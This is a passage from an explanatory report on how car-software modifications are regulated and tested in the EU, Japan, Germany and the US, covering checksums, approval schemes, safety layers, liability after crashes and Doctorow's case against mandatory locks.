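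The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, said in *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026) that the deal did the bare minimum for road safety. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to adopt the deal formally, and each country must then write it into national law, so owners won't notice a difference at their next inspection.

How well the new checks detect altered software will depend on how stations carry them out. An inspector who only looks for fault codes may pass a car with altered emergency-braking firmware, because that firmware may report no fault. Comparing its checksum with the manufacturer's register would detect the change. Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to keep the necessary records, so stations mainly lack a reliable way to obtain the checksum from the car.

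### Japan's permission for program modifications

Japan goes further than the UN regulations by requiring permission for certain software modifications to cars already in use. Its parliament added the requirement to the Road Transport Vehicle Act in 2019, and it took effect in November 2020. It covers a modification if an unsuitable program could make the car fail the national safety standards, which include exhaust emissions as well as brakes and steering.

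The requirement applies to anyone who makes such a modification over a network or by other specified means, and to anyone who supplies the program for someone else to do so. A carmaker that sends a brake update to its customers therefore needs permission from the transport ministry. As the Act is worded, a volunteer who put modified brake firmware online for Japanese owners to install could also need permission. US safety law, by contrast, might not prohibit distributing a file that disables stability control.

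The Act allows anyone who intends to carry out or supply such a modification to apply for permission, not only carmakers. But an applicant must show that it has the ability and organisation to do the work properly, which includes managing its software and protecting it against attack. The modified vehicles must still meet the safety standards. A carmaker can largely rely on the systems it already runs for Regulations 155 and 156.

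An individual could apply in principle but would find it very hard to qualify. For the braking update, she would need to know which versions of the brake unit her users had, prove that the new firmware worked with each, deliver it securely and deal with weaknesses that emerged later. A tuning company with engineers and test facilities has a better chance. An open-source project would probably need a company or foundation to apply on its behalf and take responsibility for one official version.

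The Act also forbids anyone, including owners, to modify a vehicle so that it no longer meets the safety standards. Japan therefore has no general exemption for owners like the one in US safety law. Private cars need an inspection three years after their first registration and every two years after that. Since October 2024, inspectors have also read certain fault codes from newer Japanese models, but a car whose software suppresses those codes could pass this check.

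### Who can obtain approval

The rules give different answers to whether anyone but the manufacturer can obtain approval for changed control software:

| Rule | A company other than the carmaker | An individual owner |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | No, unless it represents the carmaker | No |
| Euro 7 | Only as part of a replacement pollution control system | Not realistically |
| German operating permit | Yes, through an approved product or an assessment of one car | Yes, for her own car and at her own cost |
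| Japanese permission | Yes, if it shows the required capability | Possible in principle, but unlikely |

Germany's individual assessment covers the finished car, so an owner can apply for one even if the author of her software is anonymous or has abandoned the project. Another owner who wants the same software has to pay for a separate assessment. Japan's permission can cover many cars at once, but somebody has to manage the software for all of them.

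## Whether the rules for physical parts can work for code

A person who builds a car in a garage may drive it on public roads once it has passed inspection. *Is Tesla open source* (Gingerich, 2023), a Software Freedom Conservancy post, argued that software should get the same treatment. Gingerich wants Tesla to give owners its source code, but also supports certification for any software that drives a car on the road.

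The comparison between physical parts and code rests on two premises. The first is that governments already let owners alter dangerous machinery if the result stays within set limits or passes an approval or inspection. The second is that software is another part of that machinery. If both are true, the rules that make a replacement engine or a raised suspension street-legal should also work for firmware.

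### Tyres, cylinders and drivers

Owners have wide freedom to make their cars dangerous. At an April 2018 conference, transcribed in the Software Freedom Law Center's *Software Governance and Automobiles*, Eben Moglen described a driver who inflates one rear tyre to 15 pounds per square inch and a front tyre to 45. He called uneven tyre pressure the most dangerous change a person can make to a car, and said nobody would hold General Motors responsible for a resulting crash.

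But anyone with a gauge can find a wrong tyre pressure in a minute, and the fault affects only one car. Daniel Patnaik, a speaker whose client was Audi, accepted that owners may take such risks with their own cars. If an owner publishes a modification for others to use, he said, the carmaker at least needs to know about it and decide how to react. The distinction is useful because one file can reach thousands of cars. Patnaik was less convincing when he called tyre pressure the owner's own risk, since the car may hit somebody else.

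The second premise is that software is a part like any other. Mechanical work often depends on software. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the ABA Journal that someone who replaces a cylinder may have to change variables in the software before the engine will run properly (*Digital rights group asks US Copyright Office for car-owner exemptions*). The right to replace the cylinder is of little use to an owner who isn't also allowed to change the software.

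A steering program, however, also does some of the driver's work. Authorities license drivers after watching them drive for about half an hour, and assume that someone who copes with ordinary traffic will also avoid a parked police car. Long experience with human drivers justifies that assumption, but there is no similar basis for applying it to a neural network, which may steer well for hours and then miss an obstacle that any learner would see. The premise therefore holds poorly for a driving model, though it holds well for a fuel table.

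### What exact copying makes easier

In some ways, code is easier to regulate than physical parts. Two springs from the same factory differ slightly, and both weaken with age, but copies of a file are identical, so a laboratory needs to test only one copy of a tune. The result doesn't apply to every engine, though, because a tune that keeps emissions low in the test car may cause more pollution in a car with worn injectors.

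Code is also easier to identify than a physical part, because a checksum is calculated from the file's contents, while a counterfeiter can stamp a genuine part number on a bad spring. A 32-bit checksum is too weak for this purpose. It has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can find a different file with the same one. A modern 256-bit cryptographic hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody has publicly shown how to produce a second file with the same hash as a given file.

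Anyone who wants to check that a car is running a project's published source code must also be able to compile that source into exactly the same file. Compilers often insert details such as the date, which change the file's hash, so the project has to remove them first.

Rapid change is a problem for carmakers too. At the same conference, Nicholas McGuire predicted that carmakers would update self-driving cars about every two weeks. He argued that once the industry could keep track of its own changes, owners' changes would be much easier to handle.

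### Where code differs from metal

Refitting an illegal exhaust after an inspection takes tools and perhaps an afternoon, whereas reloading modified firmware takes minutes and leaves no worn or missing part for anyone to notice.

Software faults can also affect many cars at once. Suppose 10,000 cars have a weak bolt, and each bolt has a 1 percent chance of breaking in a given year. About 100 will break, roughly two a week, and after the first few somebody will probably warn the other owners. Now suppose the same cars instead share a software fault triggered only by an unusual satellite signal, which has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year. The average is still 100 failures a year, but most years have none, and when the signal does occur, all 10,000 cars fail the same morning.

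*Kill Switch* (2019), by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, warned of a hypothetical attack in which malicious code spreads between connected cars and lies dormant until a set date. The warning applies at least as strongly to carmakers, because a fault in a manufacturer's update for two million cars endangers more people than the same fault in a fork with 2,000 users.

A spring that is 2 percent stiffer changes a car's handling slightly, but a small edit to a program can have a disproportionate effect. Suppose a steering program stores the car's speed in one byte, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. A volunteer who wants finer control changes the unit from one kilometre per hour to half a kilometre per hour, so the byte can now store speeds only up to 127.5 kilometres per hour. At 128 it rolls over to zero, and the program treats the car as stationary and allows the strong steering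 commands meant for parking. A test drive at 120 would not reveal the mistake.

A reviewer could find that error by reading the code, but a driving model has no list of behaviours to read, so someone has to test it. On the road, that takes a very long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system does no worse than the US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a tester who sees no deaths needs about

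3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million = 250 million miles

A thousand cars covering 12,000 miles a year each would need almost 21 years, and a new model would start the count again.

Track tests are faster, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five speeds, four kinds of obstacle, three levels of light and three road layouts make 180 situations. After ten clean runs in one situation, the failure rate there could still be as high as 26 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs, or 54,000 across all 180 situations. Track tests are much better at rejecting a bad system than at proving a good one safe, since a system that usually misses a stopped car at night will fail within the first few runs.

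### The four tools applied to three changes

The usefulness of each street-legal tool depends on what the software controls:

| Tool | Entertainment change | Engine tune | Steering program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits an owner can measure | Works, for example a ban on video in front of a moving car's driver | Works poorly, because few owners have an exhaust analyser | Works for steering strength and driver override, but not for recognising obstacles |
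| Advance approval | Costs more than the risk justifies | Works for a fixed version | Possible for a fixed version, after extensive tests |
| Inspection of one car | A quick check is enough | Works if the inspector measures the exhaust and records the checksum | Can check the installation, but not how the program drives |
| Engineer's certificate | Rarely needed | Works for unusual engines, with an emissions test | Can cover the installation and driver override only |

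The entertainment column depends on the dashboard computer having no access to the brakes, which was not the case in the Jeep that researchers took over in 2015. Shuttleworth and Moglen describe how a carmaker could enforce that separation. In their example, an owner wants her media player to record the family singing on the way to school. She gives the carmaker her vehicle identification number and receives the source code and two signed files. One file lets her install her version on that car, and the other lists what the program may access. The carmaker can give her version less access than the original had. With those limits in place, lawmakers need little more than a rule against distracting the driver.

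Approval and individual inspection both produce direct evidence of an engine tune's emissions, because a laboratory can measure them. This evidence covers only the tested version, and someone also has to check the vehicle's diagnostics, as California's approval process requires.

All four tools can help with the parts of a steering program that resemble machinery. An inspector can press the brake pedal to see whether the steering disengages, or check that the camera points straight ahead. These checks do not show whether the program will recognise a lorry across the road, and an engineer could not reliably certify that after an afternoon's work.

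### Options for the design of the rules

Australia sets stricter requirements for an engine swap than for a roof rack, and rules scaled to hazard would extend that practice to software. A lone developer would pay nothing to publish a dashboard display, thousands of dollars to test a tune, and far more to show that a steering program is safe. The easiest way to evade these rules would be to misclassify a program, for example by labeling an app as entertainment when it also sends steering commands. Regulators could prevent much of this by classifying each program by the control units it can command, regardless of how its author describes it.

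Regulators could separately approve a fixed safety layer that sits beneath free code, so that they only had to approve a small program that seldom changes. openpilot already has such a layer, though no authority has approved it. Developers who changed only the code above the layer would not need their own approval for the functions the layer fully controls, but somebody would have to pay to have the layer approved for each family of cars. The easiest way to evade the layer is to replace its firmware, as Apilot's developer did. Building the layer into the carmaker's steering unit would make that harder. The layer could prevent a sudden swerve but not a failure to brake, unless the car also had emergency braking that free code couldn't switch off. The layer would do little to control emissions, because they depend on the whole calibration.

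Authorities could also approve particular builds and recognise them by checksum. This suits software that changes rarely, because each new build would need its own test. A developer who issued six versions of a tune a year, at $15,000 a test, would spend $90,000. An authority could reduce delays by letting developers release urgent corrections before it tests them, much as California will let established companies sell parts during a review. Owners could most easily evade the rule by loading another build after the inspection. A more skilled owner could make the program report the approved checksum, unless separate hardware calculated it.

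Computer companies have tried to build such hardware before. Determann and Perens recount the dispute over "trusted computing", in which a computer proves to an outsider that nobody has modified its programs. Critics objected that the same technology can protect a computer against its own user. In a car, it could let an inspector detect a false checksum, but a carmaker could also use it to refuse service to anyone with modified software, even if the modification is legal.

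An engineer's sign-off shifts most of the cost from the developer to each owner. The developer has to document her program well enough for a stranger to assess it, which takes time but not necessarily money. The owner pays the engineer, whose fee has to cover insurance. This makes sense for a rare engine or for controls adapted to one disabled driver, but little sense for a program with 10,000 users, because thousands of engineers would repeat the same work. An owner could also load a different file after the sign-off. If the certificate recorded the approved file's checksum, an inspector could at least detect the change later.

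Off-road-only modes would give owners more freedom where other people face less risk. Shuttleworth and Moglen suggest that a car could let its owner make broader changes on her own property than on public roads. The developer would only need to add a check of the car's position. But anyone could delete that check from open-source code or feed the car a false position. A label reading "off-road use only" would not enforce the mode or prevent a driver from switching it while moving. The mode would be more reliable if a locked factory unit enforced it and allowed switching only while the car was parked.

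Finally, the law could put duties on sellers instead of owners. This matches Patnaik's distinction between changing one's own car and giving the change to others, and regulators would have far fewer people to supervise. The effect on a lone developer depends on whether giving software away counts as supplying it. If it doesn't, she has no duties, but a company could avoid them too by giving away a harmful file and selling the cable that loads it. If it does, she faces the same legal risk as a company, and the easiest way to evade the law is to publish anonymously from abroad. Determann and Perens warned that authorities would find it much harder to enforce safety rules against thousands of app providers than against a few large carmakers.

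No single option works for every kind of software. For a tune, the most practical combination is probably an approved build, a checksum recorded by independent hardware and a duty on whoever distributes the tune. A steering program would also need a protected safety layer and track tests whenever its driving model changed.

### "Open Cars" and the replies to it

The fullest case for letting outsiders supply car software is still "Open Cars", the 2017 article by Determann, a lawyer, and Perens, a founder of the open-source movement. They distinguish several degrees of openness. Open interfaces let other companies' equipment connect to the car, and an open platform lets other people's programs run on the car's computers. A manufacturer can also publish its source code for inspection without letting anyone reuse it. Open-source licensing goes further and lets people change and share the code.

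Determann and Perens conclude that openness would help competition, innovation and the environment. A closed car may become obsolete as quickly as a phone if its manufacturer stops updating it. But they want strict safety rules, as rigorous for add-on suppliers as for carmakers, and admit that small companies have less money and expertise for testing. Their proposal is therefore more cautious than a general right to run any code, and more expensive for volunteers.

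Carmakers' main worry is product liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, tells courts to consider foreseeable alterations when judging a product's design. An injured person might therefore argue that a carmaker should have foreseen dangerous software and made it harder to install.

The New York cases that Determann and Perens discuss differ on how far a manufacturer is responsible after someone alters its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a user had altered a plastic-moulding machine and compromised its safety mechanism. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because its duty did not extend to "designing a product that is impossible to abuse". But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people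 about the danger of such a change.

Determann and Perens want courts to hold the makers and sellers of aftermarket products liable, and to sharply narrow the duty to warn, since no carmaker can track every combination of modifications. If courts won't do this, the two suggest legislation, and point out that Congress has protected online services and the makers of small aircraft and firearms from some claims. Some states, including Michigan and Nevada, had already passed laws to protect carmakers from claims over certain modifications, such as self-driving conversion kits.

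This kind of protection from liability is fair when the outsider's code caused the crash. It would be too generous if the carmaker had let a media player send commands to the brakes, because separating those systems is the carmaker's job. A law could protect the carmaker from liability for faults in the added program while leaving it liable for isolating that program poorly.

In 2018, Moglen offered carmakers a different reason to open their cars. He told Patnaik that by insisting on control of all the software, they were taking on all the liability for it. Shuttleworth and Moglen proposed that each carmaker publish a record of the modifications it had permitted, listed by vehicle identification number without the owner's name. After a crash, the carmaker could prove which software was installed and whether the owner had changed it. It could also restore the official version automatically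 before servicing the car or considering a warranty claim.

Patnaik answered that governments and courts expect manufacturers to watch what people do with their products. Germany's highest civil court held in 1986 that a motorcycle maker's duty to monitor its products can extend to other companies' accessories. The proposed record would help a carmaker show that an owner's code caused a crash, but a carmaker that knew from the record which cars ran a dangerous program would also find it harder to explain why it had warned nobody.

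### Who pays after a crash

Suppose a workshop in California installs a free steering program in a customer's car. The car drifts out of its lane while the customer is looking at her phone and injures a cyclist, whose losses come to $900,000.

The cyclist will usually claim against the driver first, because the driver was supposed to be supervising the car. Her insurer would pay up to the limit of her policy. California's minimum cover for one injured person is $30,000. If she had only that, the remaining $870,000 would have to come from her own assets or from someone else. The insurer might also dispute the policy if she had hidden the modification.

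The workshop would be liable if its careless work, such as mounting the camera at the wrong angle, contributed to the crash. It probably has business insurance, which makes it an attractive defendant. The cyclist would still have to prove the mistake, which is difficult if nobody kept a record of the installation.

The program's author is harder to sue, but her licence does not fully protect her. IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software* quoted Michael Overly, a technology lawyer, who explained that the disclaimers in the licence for Hotz's code bind the people who download it, but that an injured third party never agreed to them and could sue for negligence. American law generally reserves strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for those in the business of selling, so a company that sells a device to run the program is more exposed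 than a volunteer who gives the program away.

The EU draws a similar line in its new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product but leaves out free and open-source software that its author supplies outside any commercial activity. This protects volunteers, but an injured person then has to seek compensation from someone else.

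To recover from the carmaker, the cyclist would have to show that the original design or a missing warning contributed to the crash. In practice, she may sue everyone involved and recover most of the money from whoever is insured, even if someone else was more at fault.

Britain has a simpler scheme for vehicles that can lawfully drive themselves. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer compensates the victim first, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in a sensor, an update or an owner's edit. The insurer then has two years from the settlement to recover the money from whoever was responsible, as Keoghs' *Driverless Vehicles and Product Liability* explains.

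The insurer may refuse to pay for the policyholder's own injuries if the crash resulted directly from software changes that her policy prohibited and that she made or knew about. It may also refuse if she failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. This could apply to an owner who postpones an official update because it would erase her modification. The insurer must still compensate a stranger she hits, though it may be able to recover the money from her.

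The scheme does not cover driver assistance that a human must supervise, so it excludes openpilot. But it shows how insurance could support owner-installed software without making victims pay for the harm it causes. Insurers could also charge less for an approved build than for an unknown fork, if they could tell which one a car was running.

### Doctorow's case against mandatory locks

The writer Cory Doctorow has raised an objection that applies to every option that relies on a lock. In *The problem with self-driving cars*, a column for The Guardian, Doctorow (2015) considered the old puzzle of whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save a group of children, and asked how anyone would stop the passenger from reprogramming it. The obvious method is to build cars that accept only officially signed software and make it a crime to teach people how to get around the restriction.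 Doctorow acknowledged a strong argument for this, since a car is heavy, fast and surrounded by people.

His first objection is that people can break into every locked device, so laws that protect locks mainly ensure that owners do it without help from a legitimate business. Before Britain's telecoms regulator clarified in 2002 that unlocking a mobile phone was legal, people used downloaded programs or illegal shops. Afterwards they could have it done at a newsagent's. He concluded that self-driving cars "will never be safe" if their safety requires that nobody can alter them without permission.

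He also argued that locks make computers less secure. To keep an owner from removing a lock, the system has to hide the lock's files and programs from her, and attackers can hide their own programs the same way. Sony BMG's music CDs secretly installed software that concealed any file whose name began with a certain string of characters. Malware writers soon used that string to hide their programs from antivirus software. In a car, an attacker whose program was hidden by such a lock could control the brakes, and the owner would have no way to detect or stop the program.

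Doctorow has since focused on the power that locks give manufacturers. In his newsletter, Pluralistic (2026), he objected that copyright exemptions don't let owners share tools for breaking locks. Elsewhere in Pluralistic, he wrote that the electric-car maker Fisker had disabled all its unsold cars when it went bankrupt.

In *Cory Doctorow on Software Security and the Internet of Things*, the security expert Schneier (2015) agreed that such locks don't work and create new weaknesses. But he pointed out that society will still want some systems to stop their owners from making certain changes, and that nobody was close to solving the problem.

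*Who should control your car's software* (2015), a reply on the economics blog Digitopoly, argued that society will want limits on owners' changes to car software. When an owner's interest conflicts with other people's, a government can't rely on her to choose what is best for everyone. Liability may be enough to deal with owners who program badly, but not with those who deliberately protect themselves at others' expense. Self-driving cars also need to predict how the cars around them will behave. Owners could be allowed to make changes as long as they disclosed them, but someone with a selfish reason to alter her car could program it to hide the change.

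The strongest answer to Doctorow is that an imperfect lock can still be worthwhile. Pollution rises with the number of altered cars, so a lock that stops nine owners in ten prevents most of the harm. His own example of phone unlocking supports this, since unlocking evidently became much easier once ordinary shops could offer it. But locks are less effective when companies sell easy tools for removing emission controls. Because such tools were on sale, people removed the controls from more than half a million American diesel pickups despite locks and a federal ban.

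His security argument is strong against locks that hide the firmware, but a signature check doesn't need to hide it. A carmaker can publish the firmware and the method of checking it and keep only the signing key secret. The owner can then see exactly what her car is running, and researchers can look for faults, even though neither can install a changed version without the carmaker's permission.

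A car could accept any build that a public authority had approved, whether a carmaker or a volunteer wrote it. This would keep much of the lock's protection without giving manufacturers a veto. But somebody would have to guard the key used to sign software for many cars, and a thief who obtained it could sign harmful code that all of them would accept.
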